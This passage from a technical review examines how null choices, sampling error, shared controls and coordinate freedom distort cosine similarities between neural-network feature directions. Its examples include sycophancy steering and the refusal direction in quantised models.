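The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more pairs doesn't narrow this null distribution. For the steering direction, $A$ was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Luo and colleagues also simulated the null for 21 sets of activations, from seven layers in each of three combinations of model and behaviour. The standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and its correlation with $A$ was 0.98. All the models came from two related Qwen series, so the results may differ for other models.

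The conclusion also depended on the choice of null. Luo and colleagues steered the model with every random direction, adjusting the strength so that each changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount. None of the isotropic or principal-component directions affected sycophancy as much as the real one. Four of the sign-randomised directions did, and all four had cosines of at least 0.80 with the real direction. The corrected p-value for the sign-randomised null was 0.016, above the preregistered threshold of 0.01.

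Luo and colleagues analysed the cosines only after seeing this result. They do not conclude that the sign-randomised test is invalid, because its p-value is correct if swapping the two members of a pair makes no difference under the null hypothesis. But the test cannot show that a direction works better than nearby ones, and they recommend reporting $A$ and the null's cosines along with the p-value.

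In other cases the two kinds of null agree. Huang and colleagues call their threshold of 0.108 an idealised reference because the vectors in search models are anisotropic. They also ran a sign-randomised test, in which they kept the direction from irrelevant to relevant passages fixed and randomly flipped the signs of the differences between human-written and machine-written passages. The real alignment, averaged over 14 datasets, was larger than in any of the 1,000 randomisations.

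Another option is to draw random vectors from a normal distribution with the data's own mean and covariance. *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry* (Quigley, 2026) used this null to test claims about word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector. It tested measures of dimension, curvature and similar properties rather than cosines between feature directions, but the results are still relevant. Every statistic for the GloVe embeddings stood out against an isotropic null, but some no longer stood out against the matched null when the vectors had length 1. These included a measure that earlier research had taken as a sign of hierarchical structure.

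The matched null also had calibration problems. Quigley estimated its spread from only ten draws, and two samples of words from the same embedding differed by three of the null's standard deviations on some statistics. Quigley therefore treats results within about seven standard deviations as provisional, although the original threshold was three. For the Word2Vec embeddings, the null's participation ratio was 13 standard deviations too low. The participation ratio determines the spread of the cosines, so the null's cosines would also be too widely spread.

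Small samples cause the same error. With $n$ inputs, the estimate of $1/P$ is too high by about $1/n$. If the true effective dimension is 4096 and the researcher has 500 inputs, the estimated dimension is around 446, and random vectors drawn from the estimated covariance have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.047 instead of 0.016. Mixing the estimated covariance with an isotropic one can correct this, but Quigley found that it can also make the null too isotropic.

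Exceeding a matched null does not establish the cause of a result. Quigley retrained the embeddings on text with its words shuffled, which preserves how often each word occurs but destroys its contexts. One type of embedding still showed 91% of its excess curvature, so most of that excess did not require meaningful text. The equivalent control for feature directions would be to retrain the network on data without the relationship in question, which takes far more compute than shuffling labels.

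### Summaries over many features

A dictionary of $N$ feature directions has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so researchers need a summary. Two common ones are the mean absolute cosine and the mean maximum absolute cosine:

$$\bar c = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(a_i, a_j) \rvert, \qquad \rho_{\text{mm}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \max_{j \neq i} \lvert \cos(a_i, a_j) \rvert$$

The second is *SynthSAEBench*'s measure of superposition.

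For random directions the mean absolute cosine is about $0.8/\sqrt{d}$, whatever the number of features. The maximum does depend on $N$. The probability that one random cosine exceeds $t$ in size falls roughly as $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $N$ other features, about $Ne^{-dt^2/2}$ should exceed it, and setting this equal to 1 gives the typical maximum for one feature. Repeating the calculation for all $N^2/2$ pairs gives the largest cosine in the whole dictionary:

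$$\text{per feature: } \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}} \qquad\qquad \text{overall: } \sqrt{\frac{4\ln N}{d}}$$

For $N = 16{,}384$ and $d = 2304$, plausible sizes for a sparse autoencoder on a small language model, the mean absolute cosine is 0.017. The formulas give a cosine of 0.09 between a typical feature and its closest neighbour and 0.13 for the closest pair overall, both slight overestimates.

*SynthSAEBench* gives the exact distribution of the per-feature maximum. If $F_d$ is the cumulative distribution of one squared cosine, the probability that all $N-1$ cosines are at most $x$ in absolute value is $[F_d(x^2)]^{N-1}$. The paper also gives a shorter approximation, $\sqrt{\ln N/d}$, which lacks the factor of 2. For the benchmark's 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the approximation gives 0.11, whereas the exact distribution gives 0.15. Because the maximum depends on the number of features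 only through its logarithm, very large dictionaries can look nearly orthogonal. *SynthSAEBench* calculates that ten trillion random directions in 6,000 dimensions would have a mean maximum below 0.1.

Anisotropy raises the maximum too. If the same 16,384 directions were spread evenly over only 50 dimensions, the cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour would typically be about 0.55.

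When there are more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, and the Welch bound gives the minimum. Scale the directions to length 1 and put their cosines in an $N \times N$ matrix. The matrix has trace $N$ and at most $d$ non-zero eigenvalues, so its squared entries must add up to at least $N^2/d$. The diagonal accounts for $N$ of that total. Dividing the remainder among the $N(N-1)$ off-diagonal entries shows that the average squared cosine is at least

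$$\frac{N - d}{d(N-1)}$$

The largest cosine must be at least the square root of this minimum mean squared cosine, or 0.019 in the example. Random directions have a root mean square cosine of 0.021, which is within 8% of the lowest possible value. Even if a network arranged its features better than chance would, an average over pairs could therefore be only slightly lower.

The maximum can fall further below its random value. For example, the 4,096 coordinate axes of a 4096-dimensional space can be combined with the rows of a Hadamard matrix, which give another 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions whose coordinates are all $1/64$ or $-1/64$. Every cosine among these 8,192 directions is either zero or 0.016 in size, while 8,192 random directions would have a mean maximum of about 0.06. *SynthSAEBench* argues that the best possible placement is essentially no better than a random one at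 the sizes of real networks. The Hadamard example contradicts this, at least when there are only a few times as many features as dimensions. A mean maximum well below the random value would be evidence that a network spaces its features apart.

### The error from sampling pairs

With thousands of features, averaging the absolute cosine over a random sample of pairs estimates the mean well but can miss severe overlaps entirely. Suppose that each of the 16,384 features in the dictionary has one near-duplicate at a cosine of 0.9, and that the directions are otherwise random. Every feature then overlaps heavily with another, but only 8,192 of the 134 million pairs are near-duplicates.

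| Summary, for $N = 16{,}384$ and $d = 2304$ | All directions random | Each feature has a near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute cosine | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Root mean square cosine | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Mean maximum absolute cosine | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Largest absolute cosine | 0.12 | 0.90 |

A random sample of 10,000 pairs would contain 0.6 near-duplicates on average, and 54% of such samples would contain none. Over all 134 million pairs, the near-duplicates raise the mean by only 0.00005, less than half the standard error of a mean from 10,000 pairs. Finding at least one near-duplicate with 95% probability would require about 49,000 pairs. If only 1% of the features had a near-duplicate, the same probability would require nearly five million pairs.

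Scores based on averages have the same weakness even without sampling. *CBM-Bench*'s "dictionary disentanglement" score, for instance, would be 0.99 for both dictionaries in the table.

A nearest-neighbour search, which compares every feature with every other and keeps the largest cosine for each, would find all 8,192 near-duplicates. At this size, a modern graphics processor can compute all the cosines in under a second with one matrix multiplication. For larger dictionaries, *SynthSAEBench* computes the products in blocks, so that the complete matrix never has to fit in memory, and reports that this works for up to millions of features.

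If a dictionary is too large even for that, one can sample features instead of pairs and compare each sampled feature with the whole dictionary. In the example, sampling 200 features would require 3.3 million cosines and would find the near-duplicate of every sampled feature. Comparing the 200 only with one another would miss most of their near-duplicates, which would be outside the sample. It would also lower the maximum cosine expected by chance, which depends on how many directions each feature is compared with. For the same reason, mean maximum cosines from dictionaries of different sizes are comparable only after each is compared with the value expected by chance for its dictionary size.

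## How sampling error distorts the cosine

Related directions can have a cosine near zero if the sample is too small. Every estimated direction contains random error, and in a high-dimensional space the errors in two separate estimates are almost orthogonal. The more error the estimates contain, the closer their cosine gets to zero. Estimates that share examples also share errors, which can raise the cosine instead.

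### Attenuation

Suppose a researcher estimates a feature direction as the difference in means between $n$ inputs with the feature and $n$ without it. Within each group, every coordinate of the activations varies independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $a$ be the true difference between the group means, $\delta$ its length, and $\hat a = a + e$ the estimate. Each group's estimated mean has an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$ per coordinate, so $e$ has twice that, and its expected squared length is $2d\sigma^2/n$. Because the error is unrelated to $a$, the squared lengths add up:

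$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat a \rVert^2 = \delta^2 + \frac{2d\sigma^2}{n} = \delta^2\left(1 + \frac{2}{\kappa}\right), \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

The separation $\rho$ is the distance between the group means in units of the per-coordinate standard deviation.

Now take two features with the same $\kappa$, whose true directions have cosine $c$, and estimate each from its own inputs. The errors are independent, so the dot product still averages $c\delta^2$. They make both vectors longer without adding to the dot product, and the cosine shrinks:

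$$\cos(\hat a_1, \hat a_2) \approx \frac{c}{1 + 2/\kappa}$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation." If the features have different values of $\kappa$, the denominator is $\sqrt{(1 + 2/\kappa_1)(1 + 2/\kappa_2)}$. The formula applies to the cosine the estimates would have in an infinite sample, which includes any effect of correlated labels.

For $n = 100$, $\rho = 5$ and $d = 4096$, $\kappa$ is 0.61. If $\sigma = 1$, the true difference has length 5 and the error has length 9. A true cosine of 0.6 gives a dot product of 15 and squared lengths of about 107, so the measured cosine is 0.14, and an angle of 53° is measured as 82°. A cosine of 0.14 is still nine standard deviations above chance in 4096 isotropic dimensions, so a test would show that the directions are related. But a researcher who looked only at the size of the cosine could easily call them nearly orthogonal.

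| Examples per class | $\kappa$ | Measured cosine, if the true one is 0.6 | Split-half cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 300 | 1.8 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 3,000 | 18 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 61 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

A feature with $\rho = 5$ is easy to detect. In this model, a classifier using the true direction would be right 99.4% of the time. The direction estimated from 100 examples per class is 61° away from the true one, yet it classifies 89% of new inputs correctly. A direction can therefore classify well and still be too far from the true one for its cosines to be informative.

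Collecting more control examples removes only part of the sampling error. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that the variance of a CAV is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random control examples, both for differences in means and for several classifiers. Their analysis keeps the concept examples fixed because these are usually scarce. A typical concept in one widely used image collection has about 50. Adding controls does not reduce the error from the concept examples. With 100 examples of each feature and unlimited controls, the measured cosine above would rise only from 0.14 to 0.23.

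Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare patterns of brain activity. Diedrichsen, Fu and colleagues note in *Testing hypotheses about correlations between brain activation patterns* that many brain-imaging studies report "overlapping, yet partly distinct" patterns for two conditions, even though measurement noise alone strongly biases the correlations towards zero.

### The split-half cosine and its correction

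A researcher can measure how much error an estimate contains by splitting both groups in half at random, estimating the direction from each half and computing the cosine between the two results. The true cosine is 1, so any shortfall comes from error. Each half has only $n/2$ examples per class, which doubles the error variance, and the expected split-half cosine is

$$s \approx \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}$$

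Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, checked this formula by simulation in eleven settings, with $\kappa$ from 0.77 to 627. The largest discrepancy was 0.0015. The variance need not be equal in all directions, because only the total variance affects the expected length of the error. However, unequal variance makes individual cosines more variable.

The correction for attenuation needs the reliability $r = 1/(1 + 2/\kappa)$, which is the cosine expected between two independent estimates of the full size. Solving the split-half formula for $\kappa$ and substituting gives the Spearman–Brown formula, and dividing the measured cosine by the reliabilities then estimates the true one:

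$$r = \frac{2s}{1 + s}, \qquad \hat c = \frac{\cos(\hat a_1, \hat a_2)}{\sqrt{r_1 r_2}}$$

In the example with 100 examples per class, the split-half cosine is 0.13, so the reliability is $0.26/1.13$, or 0.23. Dividing the measured 0.14 by 0.23 gives back 0.6.

One can also compute the reliability $\kappa$ from an estimate of $\rho$, but the length of $\hat a$ overstates the separation because it includes the error. In the running example, the uncorrected length would give a reliability of 0.57 and a "corrected" cosine of only 0.25. In Varshney's simulation with 256 examples per class and 2048 dimensions, the uncorrected estimates were 5.0 for a true separation of 3.0 and 4.0 for a true separation of 0.5. Subtracting the expected squared length of the error from the squared length of $\hat a$ removes most of this bias, and Varshney's corrected estimates were 2.99 and 0.44.

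A split-half cosine can change how one reads a result even without a formal correction. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, estimated directions for four emotions in the speech model Moshi, each as the mean activation on emotional recordings minus the mean on neutral ones. Kuli then split the ten speakers into two halves and compared the directions estimated from each. The cosine between "angry" and "surprise" was 0.60, while the cosine between the two estimates of "angry" was only 0.65. The two emotions' directions were therefore almost as similar as the estimates allowed, though 0.60 alone would suggest only moderate overlap. A linear classifier could still distinguish angry from surprised recordings with 88% accuracy at the same layer, so the model's activations did differ between the two emotions in ways that these directions didn't capture.

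Kuli was right to split by speaker, since having the same voices in both halves would have given both estimates some of the same errors. Likewise, if a dataset contains several prompts on each topic, all the prompts on a given topic should go into the same half.

In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) also used split-half cosines as a ceiling. They told language models how costly a missed diabetes diagnosis was relative to a false alarm, and estimated a direction for raising each of the two costs. They judged the cosine between these directions against the split-half cosine of each rather than against 1. A ceiling computed from two half-samples is slightly too low for directions estimated from the whole sample, but the Spearman–Brown formula can correct it.

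### When the correction fails

If the reliability is close to zero, a small error in estimating it changes the corrected value greatly. In the running example, the split-half cosine has an expected value of 0.13. If the effective dimension were 50 instead of 4096, its standard deviation would be about 0.12, so roughly one sample in seven would give a negative value, for which the correction makes no sense. Researchers often average over many random splits, as *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes. Because the splits reuse the same data, averaging would reduce the standard deviation here by only about 30%.

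Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, show how badly the same correction can fail for correlations. They took two measures of how hard an image is for a classifier to learn, averaged each over two training runs, and correlated them within each of 100 image classes. In 70 of the classes, the corrected correlation was larger than 1 in absolute value, and the largest was about 24,000. They also proved that the correction has an infinite mean squared error even if the reliabilities come from separate training runs.

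One proposed rule is to correct a correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. In simulations with 500 units, this more than halved the error. With 50 units or fewer and low reliability, the rule mostly left the correlation uncorrected. The significance test is specific to correlations, but the same caution makes sense for cosines. If a split-half cosine is not clearly above zero, the data cannot show whether two features are orthogonal.

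The correction also assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) gives an exact identity for correlations in which the covariance between the errors is a separate term in the numerator, and dividing by the reliabilities doesn't remove that term. Li and Ni found that errors in their two measures were correlated at 0.28 when both came from the same training run, so they took each measure from a different run. Over all 50,000 images, the correction then raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88.

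### Shared control examples

Shared errors are easy to introduce when estimating feature directions. A researcher with many features may collect examples of each and subtract the same control mean $\bar h_0$ every time:

$$\hat a_1 = \bar h_1 - \bar h_0, \qquad \hat a_2 = \bar h_2 - \bar h_0$$

Suppose neither feature has any effect on the activations, so that all three groups have the same true mean and the estimated directions are pure noise. Each group has $n$ examples. The errors in $\bar h_1$ and $\bar h_2$ are independent, but the error in $\bar h_0$ appears in both directions, and it contributes $d\sigma^2/n$ to their expected dot product. Each direction has an expected squared length of $2d\sigma^2/n$. The expected cosine is therefore

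$$\frac{d\sigma^2/n}{2d\sigma^2/n} = 0.5$$

If the features do have an effect, the measured cosine is approximately

$$\cos(\hat a_1, \hat a_2) \approx \frac{c + 1/\kappa}{1 + 2/\kappa}$$

which pulls every true cosine towards 0.5. With 100 examples per group and the same $\rho$ and $d$ as before, two orthogonal features would have a measured cosine of 0.38, and two features with a true cosine of 0.6 would have one of 0.52. Dividing by the reliability would make things worse: the corrected cosine for the orthogonal pair would be 1.64.

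Giving each feature its own control examples removes the bias, and using a larger shared control group reduces it. With $n$ examples of each feature and $N$ shared controls, the expected cosine between two pure-noise directions is $n/(n + N)$, which is 0.09 when $N = 10n$. If the examples of one feature serve as the controls for another, the bias is negative, and the expected cosine between pure-noise directions is −0.5.

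Sampling errors can also overlap when one dataset supplies both sets of labels, as in CelebA. A difference in means is a weighted sum of activation vectors. The expected cosine between two errors is the cosine between the two lists of weights, which here equals the correlation between the labels. Correlated labels can therefore produce overlap even between directions that are pure noise.

Sharing controls between the halves also inflates the split-half cosine. If both halves subtract the same mean of $n$ control examples, a pure-noise direction has an expected split-half cosine of one third instead of zero. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026), a study of how genetic changes affect cells, uses a shared control mean in this way. It rightly treats its split-half cosines as a description of sampling precision, not as evidence that the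 effects replicate.

A common baseline can also raise cosines by giving the vectors a real component in common, which more data won't remove. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) estimated directions for 136 mathematical concepts in four models. When it subtracted the same baseline from every concept, the average cosine between concepts was between 0.68 and 0.84. With a non-mathematical baseline, the concept vectors had an average cosine of over 0.7 with the direction for mathematics in general, so they shared a real component. Drawing separate control examples from the same baseline for each concept would distinguish this effect from sampling bias, because the bias would disappear and the shared component would remain.

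Shared recordings and sample size may both have affected another of Kuli's comparisons. Cosines between emotions were higher when every direction came from all ten speakers, and Kuli attributes about a third of that similarity to shared voices. But those directions also shared their neutral recordings, and each came from twice as many speakers, which reduces attenuation.

### Cosines close to 1 in compressed models

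Sampling error matters for high cosines as well. Developers often quantise language models, storing their weights with fewer bits to save memory, and researchers want to know whether directions found in the original model still apply. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) reports a cosine of 0.996 between the original and quantised versions of the direction associated with refusing harmful requests in Llama-2-7B. Varshney argues that this cosine cannot be interpreted without the number of prompts, which the paper does not report.

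To find out how much two estimates of one direction differ by chance, Varshney measured $\rho$ in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1536 dimensions, using 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. Across six layers, $\rho$ ranged from 33 to 61. For these values, the formula predicts split-half cosines between 0.978 and 0.994, and the measured cosines were within 0.0008 of the predictions. These cosines compare halves of 128 prompts per class, although Varshney describes them as the agreement between two independent runs. Two independent runs with all 256 prompts per class would give slightly higher cosines, from 0.989 to 0.997.

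Attenuation hardly matters when separations are this large. But the contrast between blatantly harmful requests and everyday instructions is unusually strong, and the two sets of prompts probably also differ in topic and style. The result also depended on which prompts were used. Some of the harmless prompts referred to a missing passage, and when Varshney removed them, $\rho$ fell from 41 to 34 in one layer and rose from 55 to 59 in another.

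Llama-2-7B has $d = 4096$ dimensions, so Varshney made two alternative assumptions about its separation $\rho$. One is that $\rho$ stays at 61, and the other is that it grows with the square root of $d$, to 100.

| Prompts per class | Split-half cosine if $\rho = 61$ | Split-half cosine if $\rho = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.958 | 0.984 |
| 256 | 0.983 | 0.994 |
| 512 | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| 1,024 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

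A cosine of 0.996 would be well above the split-half value with 100 prompts per class, but could be below it with 1,024. Without $n$, we can't tell whether the 0.004 shortfall from 1 is sampling error or a small rotation. The cosine still limits how large the rotation can be. Even if the two estimates had the same errors, a true cosine of 0.9 could appear as 0.996 only if error made up 96% of each estimate's squared length. At the separations Varshney measured, error would make up about 2% with 100 prompts per class.

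Varshney then ran the comparison on Qwen with 89 prompts per class. As the null, Varshney used the split-half cosine within each quantised model rather than in the original model, because quantisation changes each prompt's activations differently and could make the estimates noisier. A rotation counted only if the quantised model's direction had a cosine with the original direction more than two standard deviations below that split-half cosine.

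| Precision | Cosine with the original direction | Split-half cosine within the quantised model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.9999 | 0.983 | No rotation detected |
| 4-bit | 0.965 | 0.980 | Rotation |

The standard deviation for the 4-bit model was 0.005, so the threshold was 0.970. The split-half cosine was 0.9825 in the original model, so the 4-bit estimates were barely noisier, and extra noise can't explain the lower cosine. The test is also conservative because the compared directions came from all 89 prompts per class and shared much of their sampling error, while the null came from separate halves.

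A cosine of 0.965 corresponds to an angle of 15°. The cosine doesn't show whether a rotation of that size affects steering, and Varshney withheld the steering results because nobody had checked the automatic refusal classifier against human judgement. The 8-bit result doesn't prove that the direction stayed the same, because the test could not detect a shortfall smaller than about 0.01. The quantisation was simulated, and all the measurements come from one small model.

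### How many examples steering vectors need

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested how quickly estimated directions stabilise as the sample grows. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun collected 500 pairs of activation vectors from Llama 2-7B-Chat, one for an answer that matched the behaviour and one for an answer that did not. Braun used the average difference over all 500 pairs as the reference direction, then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times for each size, and computed the cosine between each subset's direction and the reference. For most behaviours, the average cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150, and Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are usually enough.

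These cosines overstate the stability of the estimates because every subset was part of the reference. For pure noise, the expected cosine between the mean of $m$ vectors and the mean of all $N$ vectors, including those $m$, is $\sqrt{m/N}$. With $N = 500$, this is 0.45 for $m = 100$ and 0.55 for $m = 150$. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) describes the $m = 1$ case for brain data, where comparing one participant with a group average that includes them gives $1/\sqrt{N}$.

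The same reasoning shows what Braun's numbers imply for separate samples. If $\tau$ is the error variance of a single pair, summed over all coordinates and divided by the squared length of the true direction, the expected cosine between a subset and the reference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \tau/N}{1 + \tau/m}}$$

A cosine of 0.9 with $m = 100$ and $N = 500$ gives $\tau \approx 31$. Two disjoint samples of 100 pairs would then have an expected cosine of $1/(1 + \tau/100) \approx 0.76$. For a behaviour that just reached 0.95 with 150 pairs, the expected cosine between two disjoint samples of 150 would be 0.86. Most behaviours exceeded these thresholds, but comparing disjoint samples would have been a fairer test.

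Directions also converged faster for the behaviours that Braun could steer more effectively. For these behaviours, the differences between individual pairs pointed in more similar directions. An attenuated cosine between two behaviours could therefore partly reflect how inconsistent their examples are.

### Apparent disentanglement in CKA scores

Scores that compare whole representations can shrink in the same way. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of measurements with matching rows, usually one row per image and one column per neuron. It computes how similar each pair of rows is within each table, then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree. A score of 1 means perfect alignment, and 0 means the two representations occupy orthogonal subspaces.

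Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that the standard estimator corrects for having a limited number of rows but not for having a limited number of columns. For two tables with the same participation ratio $\gamma$ and the same number of columns $Q$, it returns approximately

$$\frac{\text{CKA}}{1 + (\gamma - 1)/Q}$$

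This has the same form as the attenuation formula. With a participation ratio of 100 and 50 recorded neurons, two perfectly aligned representations would score 0.34. Chun and colleagues derived an estimator that corrects for the sampling of both rows and columns, and tested it on recordings from about a thousand electrodes in each of two monkeys. They compared separate sets of electrodes from the same brain region, for which the true score should be 1 on average. The standard estimator gave scores that were far too low, while the new one gave scores close to 1.

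They then used CKA to measure how far the brain disentangles object categories, where a lower score between two categories means more disentanglement. For this they transposed the tables, so that the rows were the shared neurons and the columns were the images in each category. The uncorrected error therefore came from having too few images, which can happen just as easily with an artificial network.

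In V1, an early visual area that responds to simple patterns, the standard estimator gave low scores, which suggested that the categories were already disentangled. The corrected scores, however, were close to 1 for every pair. In the inferior temporal cortex, a later area that responds to whole objects, the standard scores again suggested that pairs of artificial objects were disentangled, but the corrected scores were close to 1. Pairs of natural objects did become more disentangled from early to late areas, and the corrected estimator showed this more clearly.

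## How the choice of coordinates changes the angle

The cosine between two feature directions depends on the coordinates in which a network stores its activations, even with unlimited data. One can often change those coordinates without changing the network's outputs, and most such changes alter the angle between the directions.

### The same outputs with different angles

Suppose a layer produces the activation vector $h$ and the next layer multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. Take any invertible matrix $D$, replace $h$ with $Dh$, and replace $W$ with $WD^{-1}$. Then

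$$(WD^{-1})(Dh) = Wh$$

The rest of the network receives the same numbers as before, but every feature direction $a$ has become $Da$. For example, let

$$u = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad v = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad D = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Du = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad Dv = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine rises from 0 to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, and the angle falls from 90° to 45°. Other matrices would give any cosine strictly between −1 and 1. For any set of linearly independent directions, some $D$ makes them orthogonal. If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, no $D$ makes them all orthogonal, because the Welch bound applies in every coordinate system.

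In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) tested this effect on trained networks. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Cain transformed the hidden layer and adjusted the final classifier to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosines between the activation vectors of different images changed by 0.13 on average. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the average change was 0.05, and the predictions again stayed the same.

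The size of the change depends on how unevenly $D$ stretches the space. A rotation doesn't change any cosines. When $D$ stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, cosines on CIFAR-10 changed by 0.08 on average, and 37% of images got a different nearest neighbour. These cosines are between inputs rather than feature directions, but the same algebra applies to both.

### What a change of coordinates preserves

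If the next layer reads a feature with the vector $w$, a row of $W$, the change of coordinates turns $w$ into $wD^{-1}$. Its product with a written direction stays the same:

$$(wD^{-1})(Da) = w \cdot a$$

Suppose the next layer in the example originally read the two features with $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. After the change of coordinates, the readouts are $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$. The first gives 1 on $Du$ and 0 on $Dv$, and the second does the reverse. Each readout is still unaffected by the other feature, although $Du$ and $Dv$ are now only 45° apart.

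The leakage terms $b_i \cdot a_j$ between a probe and another feature's direction are products of this kind, so they do not depend on the coordinates. The same is true of the products of encoder and decoder vectors in a sparse autoencoder. The size of all these products does depend on how the vectors are scaled. Scaling each readout to give 1 on its own feature's direction makes the products comparable. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors, as a cosine does, would make them depend on the coordinates again.

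### Label vectors in a softmax classifier

The last layer of a language model has another kind of freedom. It gives each possible next word, or token, a label vector $g(y)$, also called an unembedding, and computes the token's probability from the final activation vector $f(x)$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x) \cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x) \cdot g(y')}}$$

This is a softmax classifier, and many image classifiers also end in one. *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026) proves that for any two different label vectors, there is another model with exactly the same probabilities in which the vectors for those two labels have a cosine of 1, and another in which they have a cosine of −1.

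The proof adds one vector $v$ to every label vector. This multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{f(x) \cdot v}$, which cancels, so $v$ can be any vector. For label vectors $a$ and $b$, choosing $v = -(a+b)/2$ gives $(a-b)/2$ and $(b-a)/2$, which point in opposite directions. Choosing $v = -a + (b-a)/2$ gives $(b-a)/2$ and $3(b-a)/2$, which point in the same direction.

Nielsen's *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (2026), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of label vectors $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, which have a cosine of 0.8. Adding $(-0.75, -0.75)$ to each gives $(0.25, -0.25)$ and $(-0.25, 0.25)$, which have a cosine of −1.

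Subtracting the mean label vector removes this freedom, since every shifted version of the model then has the same centred vectors. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) adopts this convention. But the cosines don't show which labels can be likely at the same time. Nielsen constructs five centred label vectors, including $(-0.9, 0.3)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(-0.9, -0.3)$. The cosine between the first and last is 0.8, but their labels can never tie for the highest probability, because any input that raises both their logits equally raises the logit of the label between them even more. Two other labels can tie despite a cosine of about −0.6. Scaling all the vectors to length 1 doesn't solve the problem either.

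A sigmoid classifier decides separately whether each label applies, and Nielsen and Grivas show that the cosines between its label vectors determine which combinations of labels are possible. A softmax classifier ranks the labels, and finding which rankings it can produce requires the cosines between all *differences* of label vectors. Adding the same vector $v$ to every label vector leaves these differences unchanged. An invertible linear map can change their cosines, but the set of possible rankings stays the same.

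### How architecture and training limit the freedom

A trained network's coordinates are less arbitrary than this algebra suggests, because most changes of coordinates don't fit its architecture. Many networks apply a function such as ReLU to each coordinate separately. A change of coordinates can pass through a ReLU only if it does no more than reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a positive number. Even rescaling can alter angles: $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are orthogonal, but tripling the first coordinate gives them a cosine of 0.8. Cain avoided the restriction by changing coordinates just before a linear classifier.

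Normalisation layers allow fewer changes of coordinates. In many language models, each layer adds its output to a running activation vector, and the next layer divides that vector by its length before using it. A change of coordinates must then work for every layer at once and preserve relative lengths, which leaves only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. These don't change cosines, so the cosine between two directions in the running vector is the same in every exactly equivalent version of the model produced by a change of coordinates. Cain lists normalisation and these additive connections as limits on the experiments, which used small networks and changed one layer at a time.

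Normalisation still allows adding the same vector to every label vector. Using the label vectors to represent input words as well prevents this, because the shift would also change the model's inputs.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, selects among equivalent networks. For example, among networks that differ only by a vector $v$ added to every label vector, it favours the one whose label vectors average to zero, because this minimises their total squared length. But even a unique cosine can depend on arbitrary training choices. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models of the kind found in recommender systems. With one penalty, they could rescale the coordinates freely, so the cosines between items were arbitrary. In other models the cosines were unique, but the penalty implicitly controlled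 them.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training the vectors for one measure and comparing them with another. Requiring the item vectors to have length 1 during training removes the freedom to rescale, whereas normalising them afterwards does not. Bouhsine's proof needs the items to be varied enough that only rotations and reflections, which don't change cosines, keep every length at 1. If every item in a two-dimensional model were at $(\pm 0.71, \pm 0.71)$, multiplying the squared coordinates by 1.5 and 0.5 would also keep every length at 1, but would change some cosines from 0 to 0.5.

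There is also evidence that individual coordinates in trained transformers have meaning. Nalagatla reports in *Bag of Dims* that the signs of single coordinates carry semantic content in seven language, vision and audio models. This would be surprising if training chose the coordinates at random, but it does not imply that the ordinary dot product in those coordinates is the right measure of how separate two features are.

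### Centring and whitening

Since a cosine requires an origin and an inner product, researchers sometimes choose them explicitly. Centring puts the origin at the mean activation $\mu$. Whitening also rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction:

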